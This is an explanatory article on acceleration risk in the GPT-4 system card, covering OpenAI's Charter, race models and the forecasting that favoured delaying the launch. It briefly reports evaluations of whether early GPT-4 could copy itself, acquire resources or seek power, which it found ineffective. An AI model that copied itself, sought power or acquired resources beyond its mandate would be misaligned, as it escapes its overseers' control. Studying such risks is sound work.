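# Acceleration risk in the GPT-4 system card and the forecasters' advice to delay the launch

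## OpenAI, GPT-4 and the system card

OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, released its language model GPT-4 in March 2023 along with a system card, a long document on the model's risks. In section 2.12, OpenAI described acceleration risk, the danger that the release might push competing developers into a race that lowers safety standards and brings powerful AI sooner. OpenAI also reported there that it had recruited forecasters to predict how different ways of launching GPT-4 would affect this risk. They predicted less acceleration if OpenAI waited another six months, and less if it launched with quieter publicity.

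Section 2.12 fills less than a page, and OpenAI has published none of the probabilities behind it. Much of its meaning therefore depends on what kind of company OpenAI was, what it had already promised about AI races, and its existing policy on when to release a model.

### The company and its Charter

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit research organisation. By 2019 its leaders had decided that they needed billions of dollars for computing power and staff, and they set up a for-profit company governed by the nonprofit's board. Under the design announced in *OpenAI LP* (OpenAI, 2019), investors and employees could earn a return up to a fixed cap, and everything above the cap would go to the nonprofit. The cap for the first investors was 100 times what they had put in. Only a minority of board members could hold a financial stake in the company, and only members without a stake could vote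 on decisions where investors' interests might conflict with the mission.

The main investor was Microsoft. Its partnership with OpenAI started with $1 billion in 2019, according to O'Brien (2023), in *Microsoft announces major investment in artificial intelligence startup OpenAI*, and it invested again in 2021. In January 2023, seven weeks before the GPT-4 launch, OpenAI (2023) announced a third and much larger investment, worth several billion dollars over several years. Microsoft was also OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider and used its models in products such as GitHub Copilot, a programming assistant. A nonprofit board thus had the last word over a business whose largest backer had commercial plans of its own for the technology. (The structure has changed since. As OpenAI's *Our structure* sets out, the for-profit became a public benefit corporation in October 2025. The nonprofit still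 controls it and held 26% of the shares at the time of the change, against roughly 27% for Microsoft.)

All investors and employees signed agreements that placed OpenAI's Charter, adopted in 2018, above their own financial interests. In the Charter, OpenAI gave its mission as ensuring that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity, and defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". OpenAI would try to build AGI itself, but would also consider its mission fulfilled if its work helped others to do so.

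In its Charter, OpenAI wrote that it feared late-stage AGI development would become a competitive race with no time for adequate safety precautions. It promised that if another project that shared its values and took safety seriously came close to AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with that project and start assisting it. OpenAI would settle the details in case-by-case agreements, but a typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

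The assist clause applies only late in the development of AGI, when another developer is ahead and OpenAI approves of that developer. It doesn't address when OpenAI should release a product or how much to publicize it. GPT-4 raised nearly the opposite problem. It beat every existing language model on the benchmarks OpenAI reported, so OpenAI's own release might lead competitors to speed up. The underlying fear of a race is the same, though, and OpenAI quoted the clause in a footnote to the opening sentence of section 2.12.

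OpenAI also held in its Charter that it had to be at the cutting edge of AI capabilities, because policy and safety advocacy alone would not be enough to deal with AGI's effects on society. This principle conflicts with avoiding a race, since a company with that aim will keep building models that its rivals want to match. By 2023 OpenAI had committed itself to both leading and avoiding a race, and the Charter has no rule for weighing one against the other.

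The Charter's assist clause, its promise to step aside, was in force when OpenAI was deciding how to launch GPT-4. OpenAI still had the Charter on its website in June 2026, but its more recent statement of principles has no such clause. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) instead expects periods when OpenAI will have to collaborate with governments, international agencies and other AGI efforts to solve serious safety problems before going further. Desmarais (2026) compared the two texts for Euronews in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here's what's changing* and picked out the missing promise as one of the main differences.

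### What the system card covers

A system card is a developer's published account of a model's risks, how the developer tested the model and what safeguards it added. OpenAI credited the idea to earlier "model cards" and "system cards". The word "system" refers to more than the trained model, and the GPT-4 card also covers usage policies, access controls and monitoring for abuse. OpenAI published the card both separately and as an attachment to its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023).

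GPT-4 is a large language model that OpenAI first trained to predict the next word in a large body of text. OpenAI then adjusted it with reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method that rewards the kinds of answers human raters prefer. On a simulated bar exam, GPT-4 scored around the top 10% of test takers, while its predecessor, GPT-3.5, scored around the bottom 10%. In the technical report, OpenAI withheld the model's size, hardware, training data and training method, citing the safety implications of such models and "the competitive landscape".

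For the card, OpenAI examined an early version of the model that followed instructions but had few safeguards, and another close to what the public would get. More than 50 outside experts, in fields from cybersecurity to nuclear risk, probed the model for flaws, a practice known as red teaming. OpenAI also built automated tests that measured how often the model produced banned content such as hate speech or advice on self-harm.

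OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card* lists twelve areas of risk:

- hallucinations (confident false statements)
- harmful content
- bias, including poorer service for some groups of users
- disinformation and covert attempts to sway opinion
- help for people who want to build or acquire weapons
- loss of privacy
- cyberattacks
- risky behaviours that emerge as models grow more capable, such as seeking power
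- interactions with other systems
- economic impacts
- acceleration
- overreliance

Testers can look for most of these risks by using the model. Red teamers could ask GPT-4 for help with a weapon and see how it responded. The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit research group, tested whether early versions could copy themselves and acquire resources without human help, and found them ineffective at it. Where testers found a problem, OpenAI could often train the model to behave better. It reported that GPT-4 was 82% less likely than GPT-3.5 to respond to requests for disallowed content.

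Acceleration does not fit this pattern because the harm would come from the decisions other companies and governments made after seeing GPT-4, and it could arise even if the model never gave a bad answer. Red teamers therefore could not find the risk by prompting the model, and OpenAI could not remove it by retraining. OpenAI could still change the launch date, the publicity and the terms on which it sold access. But it could not run the launch twice to compare the results, which helps to explain why it turned to forecasters for this risk. It chose these experts for their scored records in forecasting competitions, whereas it chose the red teamers for their research or experience in a risk area.

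OpenAI wrote that the system card focused on safety problems to encourage further work on them, and that these problems did not necessarily outweigh GPT-4's benefits. It presented the launch as a balance between limiting risk, enabling good uses and learning from what happened.

### Iterative deployment

By then, OpenAI had an established policy of learning from release, which it calls iterative deployment. It releases successive models, each more capable than the last, so that the company and society can learn from each one. Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, traces the policy to GPT-2, an early model whose weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) the company had been nervous about releasing. He now says that worry was misplaced but that it led OpenAI to the policy.

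In February 2023, the month before it released GPT-4, OpenAI explained its reasons for gradual release in an essay, *Planning for AGI and beyond*. The essay's main argument is that if developers withhold their systems until they are very powerful, society will face them all at once and may have only one chance to get things right. Releasing systems in smaller steps would give people and institutions time to see what the technology does, adapt the economy and pass regulation while the stakes are still fairly low.

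OpenAI also argued that most expert predictions about AI had been wrong so far, which made it very hard to plan in a vacuum. It preferred a tight feedback loop, in which a developer releases a model, watches how people use it and corrects course. It also expected wide use to do good by leading to better research and spreading power among more people.

OpenAI also wrote in the essay that the balance between the benefits and harms of releasing models could shift at some point, and that it would then significantly change its plans for frequent release. One of the harms it named was "accelerating an unsafe race", but it did not say how large that danger would have to be or how anyone would measure it.

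Acceleration risk bears on the case for iterative deployment, which assumes that each release gives society time to adjust before a more powerful system arrives. If each release also makes rivals hurry, that system arrives earlier and some of the time is lost. The forecasting exercise was an attempt to estimate part of that loss. The policy also doesn't specify how long to wait between releases. OpenAI could have launched GPT-4 six months later and still have been deploying iteratively, though it would have had to wait six more months to learn from public use.

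It is somewhat awkward for OpenAI to distrust expert predictions and then commission forecasts. Its selection method partly answers this objection, because a good record in scored competitions is evidence of forecasting skill, which a reputation in AI research is not. It is harder to know whether that skill carries over to a question as unusual as this one.

### From training to launch

GPT-4 finished training in August 2022. OpenAI had started planning its deployment at the beginning of that month, and by the end of the month had begun recruiting outside experts to test the model.

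On 30 November 2022 OpenAI (2022) released ChatGPT as a free "research preview" and described it as the latest step in its iterative deployment. ChatGPT used a model from the GPT-3.5 series, which had finished training in early 2022. When ChatGPT came out, OpenAI had already been testing GPT-4, a much stronger successor, for about three months.

On 7 February 2023, Microsoft (2023) opened a limited preview of a new version of its search engine, Bing, with a chat function. It said that Bing ran on a "next-generation" OpenAI model more powerful than ChatGPT, but did not name the model. Microsoft confirmed only in the week of the GPT-4 launch that Bing had been using an early version of GPT-4 for five weeks (Fortune, 2023).

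OpenAI adversarially tested the launch version internally on 10 March 2023 and released GPT-4 on 14 March, together with the technical report and the system card. Training had ended about seven months before the release. OpenAI says it spent six of those months on safety research, risk assessment and repeated improvement of the model, and some of the safety work had begun even earlier. The delay that the forecasters considered would have been in addition to this period, which is why the card describes it as a "further" six months.

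### Section 2.12 in outline

OpenAI opens the section by saying it is concerned about how developing and releasing systems like GPT-4 could affect other AI developers. It is particularly worried about racing dynamics, introduces the term "acceleration risk", and gives this risk as one reason it spent six months on safety work before launch.

OpenAI asked its forecasters how changes to GPT-4's launch, such as its timing, communications or method of commercialisation, might affect concrete indicators of acceleration risk. They predicted that several things would reduce acceleration, including delaying deployment by a further six months and using a quieter communications strategy than OpenAI had used for GPT-3, its 2020 large language model. However, OpenAI says it had learned from recent releases that quiet communications can have limited effect, especially when a product gives people easy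 access to something new.

In a separate evaluation, OpenAI examined GPT-4's effect on international stability. It concluded that the model's most likely international effect would be to raise demand for competing products in other countries. It also identified many background conditions that can speed up AI development, including government innovation policies, informal alliances between states, the transfer of practical know-how between scientists, and export control agreements.

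OpenAI closes the section by calling its approach to forecasting acceleration "still experimental", and says that it is working on more reliable estimates.

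## What OpenAI meant by acceleration risk

OpenAI defined acceleration risk as the risk that racing dynamics would lower safety standards, spread bad norms and make AI of a given capability arrive sooner. It said that each of these effects makes AI riskier for society. Racing dynamics arise when developers hurry or take less care because they expect rivals to do so.

Because of the word "each", a release that makes powerful AI arrive sooner counts as acceleration risk even if no developer tests its models any less. But OpenAI did not explain in the card how one company's release would produce any of these effects. For background it cited only a 2013 paper with a mathematical model of an AI race, which covers only falling safety standards. Explanations of the other effects have to come from other sources, including earlier work by OpenAI's own researchers.

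### Falling safety standards

In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), published four years before the card, OpenAI researchers Askell, Brundage and Hadfield described how competition might erode safety. A careful company tests its systems, studies their social effects, and is willing to delay or abandon a product. This takes time and money, and delay is especially harmful to the company if the first to market gets the largest reward. An early company can tie in customers and secure scarce data, hardware and researchers. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) adds another advantage, which is particularly strong in AI. People's prompts and corrections give the developer data to improve its model, and the better model attracts more users.

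A release like GPT-4 could set off a decline in safety work across the industry. A rival expects to lose users while its product is behind. Another month of testing would now lose it more users than before, so it tests less and releases sooner. That puts every other developer, including the one that moved first, in a worse position and gives them the same reason to cut back. Askell and colleagues call this a race to the bottom. They class it as a collective action problem because all the companies would be better off if everyone kept up their safety work, yet each expects to gain by doing less. If they all do less, they finish in roughly the same order but with more dangerous systems.

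This happens only if being first brings a real advantage and outside pressure for safety is weak. Askell and colleagues concede that there may be no such advantage, since latecomers can copy the leader's research and learn from its mistakes. Drug companies also gain a lot from speed, but they generally don't race to the bottom on safety. The researchers think the most plausible explanation is that regulation, liability law and market forces make unsafe products costly for drug companies. They think these forces are weaker in AI, where customers can't easily judge how safe a system is and much of the harm falls on other people.

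A race also doesn't need a single prize, such as the first AGI, though much writing on AI races assumes one. GPT-4 was not AGI, but Askell and colleagues point out that companies may race indefinitely to stay ahead of one another, and that their argument still applies if being ahead is worth enough. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says that a developer that delays a model for more testing may lose market share to a less cautious one.

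### Bad norms

A norm is a shared expectation about how developers behave. OpenAI gave no example of a bad one, but examples could include launching before outside testers have finished, or publishing very little about how a model was trained, as OpenAI had just done with GPT-4. When a leading company does this and succeeds, others may copy it, and their managers can cite the precedent if staff object.

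Falling standards and bad norms can both lead to less testing. A company that cuts testing under competitive pressure might restore it once the pressure eases, but if it has come to regard light testing as normal, it may keep testing lightly even when it has plenty of time.

Norms also affect whether developers can cooperate. Askell and colleagues list trust among the factors that help companies get out of a race to the bottom, since a company is more likely to keep investing in safety if it expects others to do the same. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) makes a similar point with a model of two firms, each of which suspects that the other may be a type that never stops racing. If both firms would rather stop as long as the other does too, but trust is low enough, they always race until disaster strikes. At intermediate levels of trust, they may either stop at once or race until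 disaster, depending on what they expect of each other. At high levels, two rational firms are very unlikely to race forever. A launch that damaged trust between developers could therefore be harmful even if they learned nothing from it about building better models.

Secrecy is another norm that may spread. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that racing is likely to encourage secrecy, which would make it harder for the public to debate the risks.

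### Shorter timelines

A release can speed up the development of later systems by showing that something is possible and that people want it. Investors then put more money into the field, and companies buy more computing power and hire more researchers.

The launch of Sputnik is an example of a public demonstration that had this effect. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) recounts that the United States and the Soviet Union each knew the other had a satellite programme, but President Eisenhower gave speed a low priority because the US government underestimated Soviet progress. He reversed this after the Soviet launch in October 1957, and the first American satellite was in orbit four months later.

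People usually argue that earlier AI would be worse, despite bringing its benefits sooner, because safety work takes time and does not automatically speed up when AI development does. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) uses a toy model in which a developer is safe as long as its systems' capability stays below the level it knows how to handle. Safety research raises that level. When developers race, they have less time with each generation of systems to do safety research before the next one arrives.

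Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, turn this idea into a formal model. Firms can develop at any speed from zero to one, while a safety threshold advances at a fixed speed in between. Suppose the threshold moves at 0.6 and the firms start level with it. After ten periods at full speed, the firms' capability has risen by 10 and the threshold by 6, so they are 4 units above it. As long as they are above the threshold, a disaster that ends both firms' business could happen at any moment, and the risk does not fall as the gap widens. They would have avoided this risk by developing at 0.6.

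Slower development is not always safer, however. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models the danger from using a model of a given capability and the danger from training a stronger one whose properties nobody yet knows. A slower developer has learned more about safety by the time it reaches each level of capability, but it also spends longer at that level. With Gan's chosen values, a year of safety research cuts the danger at every later level by almost two-thirds, and delay is well worth it. But if all the danger came from models in use, and were the same at every level, going slowly would only prolong the exposure. Shorter timelines are therefore harmful mainly if the worst dangers lie in later, stronger systems and preparing for them takes years. OpenAI seems to have believed both, given its case for gradual release.

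### What the term does not cover

OpenAI covered dangers in the model itself elsewhere in the card, such as in Section 2.9, which discusses whether GPT-4 might make long-term plans or seek power and resources. Askell and colleagues would call acceleration a structural risk, a term they take from Zwetsloot and Dafoe for harm that a technology causes by changing people's circumstances and incentives rather than through accidents or misuse. Acceleration is still connected to dangers in the model, because a race makes it more likely that some developer will release a power-seeking model without noticing the problem.

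Acceleration risk is also separate from rapid economic change, the subject of section 2.11, where OpenAI considered whether GPT-4 would displace workers, lower wages or widen inequality. A model could have all these effects without making any other developer hurry, and a striking laboratory demonstration could start a race before anyone had used the technology at work.

Acceleration risk is harder to separate from AI that speeds up AI research partly because of a missing discussion in the card. In section 2.11, OpenAI wrote that AI might plausibly speed up technological development, "especially the development of better AI systems", and referred readers to the section on acceleration for a discussion. That section, 2.12, does not discuss this and mentions shorter timelines only as a result of racing.

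The mechanisms differ because AI that helps researchers would shorten timelines even if the world had only one developer. Gan's model has a separate term for this effect, covering the period between an AI that can automate machine learning engineering and one that surpasses human scientists in every field. By the end of that period, the same computing power produces research ten times as fast as at the beginning. How hard the labs race is a separate choice about how much of their computing power to put into research. But AI that helps researchers can also intensify the race. Choi and colleagues describe an "intelligence feedback loop", in which the lab with the best internal models builds the next ones faster. This makes a lead more valuable and gives every lab a stronger reason to race for it.

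### Hard cases

A release that shortens timelines but also leads developers to spend more on safety would still pose acceleration risk under OpenAI's definition, because it has one of the three effects. Whether it makes the world more dangerous depends on how much the extra spending improves safety.

Gan's figures suggest that it would have to be a lot of money. Gan assumes that half of learning about safety needs no dedicated computing power, and that the other half grows with the square root of the share of computing power that goes to safety. Quadrupling that share therefore makes learning only 1.5 times as fast. If a race halved the time available, developers who quadrupled the share would still learn a quarter less about safety than they would have without the race. To learn as much, they would have to raise the share ninefold, from 5% of their computing power to 45%. Nobody has measured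 whether safety research works this way, but the figures show why money may be a poor substitute for time.

In other models, more spending can reduce the risk. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide their resources between speed and safety. Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI closer, but the effect on the risk of catastrophe depends on how many firms there are. Up to a critical number, extra resources can make the outcome safer, because firms spend some of them on safety. Beyond that number, extra resources make the outcome more dangerous. If this is right, OpenAI was wrong to treat shorter timelines as a danger in every case.

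The effect of competition on safety spending also depends on which company is spending. OpenAI sells access to its models to other companies, which build products on them. Tsoy (2026) models this kind of supply chain in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* and finds that competition generally pushes the companies building the products to invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's profits. The company that supplies the underlying AI model may invest too little, because it doesn't receive the full value of what it spends. Competition after a launch could therefore make chatbots and other products safer while leaving the models behind them undertested.

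A release may also spread a good norm. Other developers might see OpenAI's system card and start to publish their own. OpenAI clearly hoped for this kind of influence, since it ended the card by encouraging other developers to use several layers of safeguards and to test for dangers that emerge only in more capable models. But OpenAI's definition of acceleration risk includes only bad norms, so the risk has to be weighed against any good that the release does. That good is hard to measure. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, several leading developers have voluntarily adopted common safety measures, but there is little evidence on how well these work in the long term.

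The acceleration risk of a release is best understood as the part of the race that would not have happened without it. OpenAI asked its forecasters about this kind of difference. The hardest case is when rivals would have moved anyway. If a competitor was going to launch a similar model on the same day whatever OpenAI did, there might be a fierce race to which the GPT-4 release added nothing.

How large that part is depends on how rivals respond to restraint. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are fairly optimistic. According to *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, a University of Chicago article about their paper, if one company can convincingly commit itself to a slower and safer path, its competitors should slow down too. In Gan's model, rivals slow down only part of the way, and one lab's restraint achieves much less than a rule that binds every lab. *Racing to Ruin*,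 by Fudenberg and Koh, finds that a firm keeps going whatever its rival does when the risk of disaster is small compared with the profits from going further, but wants to stop if its rival stops when the risk is large. Most developers in early 2023 probably saw themselves in the low-risk situation, so restraint by OpenAI alone is unlikely to have stopped them, though it might have delayed them.

### The race model that OpenAI cited

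The background paper in OpenAI's footnote is by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, a short technical report from the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre in Oxford. (Later papers often give its date as 2016, when it appeared in the journal *AI and Society*.) In the model, several teams compete to build the first true AI, which is so powerful that the race ends when one of them succeeds. Three quantities describe each team:

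- Capability is the team's skill at building AI. It is a random number between zero and some maximum, with every value equally likely. A high maximum means that skill matters more than willingness to take risks.
- Safety is the level of precaution that the team chooses, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). It is also the probability that the team's AI works as intended if the team wins. Otherwise there is a disaster.
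- Enmity is how much the team minds losing, also from 0 to 1. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 minus enmity. At an enmity of 0 it doesn't care who wins. At 1 it regards a rival's success as no better than a disaster.

A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. Precautions therefore slow a team down. Only the winner's precautions affect whether there is a disaster.

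Armstrong and colleagues solve the model for three cases: teams know nobody's capability, not even their own; each team knows only its own (private information); or every team knows everyone's (public information). In each case the solution is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can gain by changing only its own.

The result for public information is simple enough to derive here. Let *s* be the leader's safety, *e* the enmity and *d* the leader's advantage in capability over the runner-up. The runner-up can accept defeat, which is worth (1 − *e*)*s* to it: the chance that the leader's AI works, multiplied by the value of a rival's success. Or it can overtake by cutting its own safety to just below *s* − *d*. It then wins, and its AI works with a probability of just under *s* − *d*, which is also the value of this option. Overtaking is the better choice if

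*s* − *d* > (1 − *e*)*s*, which simplifies to *s* > *d*/*e*.

The leader can therefore raise its safety as far as *d*/*e* without tempting the runner-up to overtake. It has no reason to choose less, since it wins anyway and less safety would only make a disaster more likely. So the leader's safety equals its lead divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1. Armstrong and colleagues give the same formula, and Emery-Xu and colleagues derive it as a special case of a more general model.

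With an enmity of 0.5 and a lead of 0.2, the leader chooses a safety of 0.4, which leaves a 60% chance of disaster. Accepting defeat is then worth 0.2 to the runner-up, half of the leader's safety. To overtake, the runner-up would have to cut its own safety to just under 0.2, so overtaking would be worth slightly less than accepting defeat. If the leader chose 0.6 instead, accepting defeat would be worth 0.3 and overtaking almost 0.4, so the runner-up would take the risk. With a lead of 0.4, the leader can choose a safety of 0.8 without giving the runner-up a reason to overtake, and the chance of disaster falls to 20%.

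The same formula gives these chances of disaster for other values:

| Leader's advantage | Enmity 0.25 | Enmity 0.5 | Enmity 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 60% | 80% | 90% |
| 0.2 | 20% | 60% | 80% |
| 0.4 | 0% | 20% | 60% |
| 0.5 | 0% | 0% | 50% |

In this model, a large lead makes disaster less likely, which slightly weakens the argument that OpenAI should worry about being ahead. If GPT-4 had only shown that OpenAI was far in front, the formula would predict more caution. The danger comes from a close race, so a launch would do harm if it helped rivals catch up, for example by showing them what to aim for or by bringing them new investment. If the lead shrank from 0.4 to 0.2 at an enmity of 0.5, the chance of disaster would triple.

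### More teams and more information

If nobody knows any team's capability, every team chooses the same safety level and has the same chance of winning. That safety level is the maximum capability divided by the product of enmity and the number of teams, again capped at 1. If each team knows only its own capability, more capable teams choose higher safety levels because they expect to win without taking risks.

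The formulas in the paper give the following chances of disaster for a few sample races:

| Race | No information | Private information | Public information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, enmity 0.5, maximum capability 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 teams, enmity 0.5, maximum capability 1 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 2 teams, enmity 1, maximum capability 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

Extra teams make the race more dangerous in most situations. They always do so with no information or public information, unless the teams already choose complete safety and would still choose it with more competitors. With private information, extra teams can reduce the danger if skill matters a great deal, because only weak teams then take big risks and the winner is less likely to be weak when there are more teams.

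Armstrong and colleagues were more surprised to find that the race is safest when no team knows anything about any team's capabilities. Whether private or public information is worse depends on the model's other parameters. With private information, a dangerous outcome requires a weak winner, so all the teams must be weak. With public information, it requires only that the top two teams be close in capability. As skill becomes more important, the chance that every team is weak falls quickly, while close contests remain fairly common, so public information becomes more dangerous than private.

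The researchers thought in 2013 that real AI teams were close to having no information, because the teams knew what staff and money they had but not how hard AI was or which methods would work. A launch such as GPT-4's shows other developers how capable OpenAI is. They also learn that large language models can reach this level, which tells them something about their own chances. In the model, moving from no information to either of the other conditions never makes the race safer. This may be the closest connection between the 2013 paper and OpenAI's decision about how to launch.

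### What later models change

The 2013 model has a single race with no dates and a fixed set of teams, so timelines cannot shorten, norms cannot spread, and no newcomers can arrive. Nobody releases a product before the race ends, so there are no launches to delay or publicize. Armstrong and colleagues knew the model was simple and suggested refinements such as uncertain information, different levels of enmity between different teams, and a race that unfolds over time. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points to another simplification, which is that a disaster is equally bad for every firm.

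Emery-Xu and colleagues add luck to the 2013 model, in which the team with the highest score always wins. In their version, a higher score only improves a team's odds. They call a race "decisive" if a small advantage changes the odds a lot, and they find that decisive races are usually more dangerous. Adding luck also changes the finding on information. If a race is extremely decisive and enmity is high, public information is more dangerous than private information, as in the 2013 paper. Otherwise public information is safer, because teams that find out they are far apart compete less. They also find that races in which the loser runs dangerous tests too are more dangerous than races in which only the winner does.

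Information looks even better in models where firms can react to each other. In *Racing to Ruin*, a firm that stops knows its rival will see this and may stop too, so visibility helps both hold back. If they learn of each other's moves too slowly, they may race forever. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh similarly find that when firms hide new capabilities until deployment, a longer lag between development and deployment lets a firm build a bigger lead before its rival responds, which makes breaking away more tempting. This complicates the case for a delayed launch, because a company that holds back a finished model also hides its progress from its rivals.

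Recent work focuses more on the number of competitors. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that when the same total resources are spread over more firms, the firms shift from safety towards speed. Above the critical number of firms mentioned earlier, they race even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. A firm would suffer from a catastrophe whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win.

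Gan estimates how racing between AI labs affects the risk of catastrophe. With three labs, the period between AI that automates machine learning engineering and AI that surpasses all human scientists would last 18 months if they race and 69 months under a common rule. The estimate relies on a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, in which full-speed development has a 75% chance of ending in catastrophe. Gan treats that figure as the top of a range. In this scenario, the common rule would cut the chance to about 4%. Requiring every lab to spend a quarter of its computing power on safety, without limiting its speed, would cut it only to about 54%.

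Other researchers have studied races with repeated decisions, which are closer to a series of model releases. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) uses a game in which companies choose between safe and unsafe development in every round. A safe choice moves a company forward one step and lowers its payoff, while an unsafe choice moves it one and a half steps. The race ends after a number of rounds unknown to the players, and the company in front wins a prize. Every unsafe choice increases the risk that the winner suffers a setback. The unsafe choice is always better when a round is considered alone. The setback can come only at the end, which makes it easy to put off caution until the next round.

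The model by Choi and colleagues comes closest to OpenAI's situation because its firms choose when to release. Each of two firms can deploy its AI now or test it privately for another period. The first to deploy gains a larger market share, but its AI may turn out to be unsafe. If the advantage of being first is large, both may release too early, sometimes only because each expects the other to. When private testing reveals little and the two systems are similar, each firm may instead wait for the other to deploy so that it can learn from the result. Letting competitors learn from a launch is one of the benefits OpenAI claimed for iterative deployment.

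These models still largely omit the effects of publicity. They cover only what competitors learn about each other, whereas a real launch also reaches investors, governments and customers, who may then push developers to move faster.

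## What the forecasters were asked and what they predicted

OpenAI asked its forecasters to estimate what Google or any other competitor would do if GPT-4 came out in March 2023 rather than six months later. A race model can show why a launch might be dangerous, but not how particular competitors would respond. OpenAI's published account of the exercise consists of three sentences and a footnote in the system card, plus a line in the technical report's staff credits.

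### What OpenAI disclosed

OpenAI gave three examples of the launch features that the forecasters considered: timing, communication strategy and method of commercialisation. It didn't say which methods of commercialisation they compared, but the options might have included selling access to the public, restricting it to approved developers, or leaving sales to Microsoft.

For each change, the forecasters predicted the effect on "concrete indicators" of acceleration risk. Whether the AI field has accelerated is too vague to score, so forecasters use an indicator, an event that people can check, such as a named company releasing a model with a certain test score by a certain date. OpenAI did not name its indicators, but plausible ones would be the date of a rival's next release, the size of that rival's largest training run, or the amount that investors put into AI start-ups.

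Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker, noted in a review of past AI forecasts that an indicator can be easy to check but measure the wrong thing. Some of the forecasting questions were about the world's most powerful supercomputers, which mostly run numerical simulations and have little to do with AI. Others were about the number of new research papers over about six months, which may depend more on conference deadlines than on progress.

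Good indicators are also harder to find for some parts of acceleration risk than for others. Release dates are public, but a company that cuts its testing from three months to one doesn't have to tell anyone. If most of OpenAI's indicators measured speed, the forecasts had little bearing on safety standards or norms, the other two parts of its definition. The card offers weak support for this reading, since OpenAI wrote that the measures would reduce "acceleration", not "acceleration risk".

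The forecasters expected "several things" to reduce acceleration, but OpenAI named only two of them, a further six months' delay and quieter communications. It reported no result for commercialisation and did not say whether the forecasters thought any option would make acceleration worse.

OpenAI called the method experimental and promised better estimates, but it does not seem to have published any for its later models.

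### What OpenAI left out

OpenAI did not publish:

- the forecasters' names, or how many there were
- the questions they answered
- their probabilities
- how much each measure would reduce acceleration
- when the exercise took place

The most important omission is the size of the predicted effects. OpenAI could truthfully have reported that delay would reduce acceleration whether the forecasters thought it would lower the chance of some worrying event from 60% to 58% or from 60% to 20%. It is also unclear whether the forecasters agreed with one another. A median can show a small reduction even if a large minority expected none.

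OpenAI also didn't mention whether the forecasters had used GPT-4. How strongly rivals react to a model depends on how good it is, and in 2022 only a small group of people knew how good GPT-4 was. A forecaster who imagined a slightly better GPT-3.5 would have been judging a different model from the one that someone with a week's access to GPT-4 had in mind.

The forecasters compared the communications strategy with the GPT-3 launch of 2020, although ChatGPT would have been the obvious comparison after its release in November 2022. OpenAI then added, as its own observation, that "recent deployments" had shown the limits of quiet communications. This weakly suggests that the forecasters finished before ChatGPT came out, or at least before its success was clear. If so, they made their predictions without knowing how fiercely competitors would react to a popular chatbot. But OpenAI may have chosen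 GPT-3 because it was the last model in the series with a major launch of its own.

### The staff who worked on it

The technical report credits four OpenAI employees, Alan Hickey, Daniel Kokotajlo, Cullen O'Keefe and Sarah Shoker, with "acceleration forecasting". All four also helped to test the model adversarially and to write or inform the system card. The credits are alphabetical, so their order doesn't show who led the work. They also don't show whether any of the four made forecasts themselves.

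O'Keefe, a lawyer, had helped develop the windfall clause, a proposal that AI companies commit in advance to sharing extreme profits. Shoker led OpenAI's Geopolitics Team, which studied the effects of AGI on international security, according to Lawfare's profile *Sarah Shoker*. She was also the only person credited with testing GPT-4 for dangers to national security and arms control.

Kokotajlo is the best known of the four as a forecaster. In 2021 he published *What 2026 Looks Like*, a year-by-year story of how he expected AI to develop, and OpenAI hired him in 2022. In *AGI Lab Transparency Requirements & Whistleblower Protections*, a 2024 episode of The Cognitive Revolution podcast, he described his job there as mostly forecasting and strategic thinking about how to prepare for AGI. The blogger Scott Alexander, who later worked with him, writes in *Introducing AI 2027* (2025) that Kokotajlo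 could not speculate freely in public while at OpenAI.

None of the four seems to have published an account of the exercise. Kokotajlo would be the most likely to do so. He left OpenAI in April 2024 because he had lost hope that it would handle AGI responsibly, and he refused to sign an exit agreement that would have stopped him from criticising it. He has since talked a lot about racing in general. In a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation with a podcast, he argued that AI companies could make their models harder to steal by keeping research teams apart and limiting who can access the model weights, but had largely decided against it because it would put them behind their rivals.

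### Why a track record counted as expertise

OpenAI judged its forecasters' expertise by their "quantitative track record in competitive forecasting environments", citing *Superforecasting* (2015) by the psychologist Philip Tetlock and the journalist Dan Gardner.

Tetlock had spent about two decades collecting predictions from 284 people who made a living commenting or advising on politics and economics. On average they did little better than chance on many of the questions, and the famous ones tended to do worse. Knowledge of a subject was therefore a poor guide to who would predict it well. The alternative was to have many people forecast and score them to see who did best.

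He got the chance in 2011, when IARPA, a research agency of the American intelligence services, started a four-year forecasting tournament. Five university teams had to submit daily probabilities on nearly 500 questions about world affairs, such as whether a country would leave the eurozone by a given date. Most of the questions had a horizon of between one month and one year. Tetlock and Barbara Mellers led one of the teams, the Good Judgment Project, which recruited thousands of volunteers. It randomly assigned them to work alone or in groups, with or without a short training course, to measure what helped.

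The tournament used the Brier score, which is based on the square of a forecast's error. The version that Tetlock and Gardner describe adds the squared errors on "yes" and "no", so 0 is perfect, 2 is the worst possible score, and always answering 50% gets 0.5. A forecaster who gives an event a 70% chance scores 0.3² + 0.3² = 0.18 if it happens and 0.7² + 0.7² = 0.98 if it doesn't.

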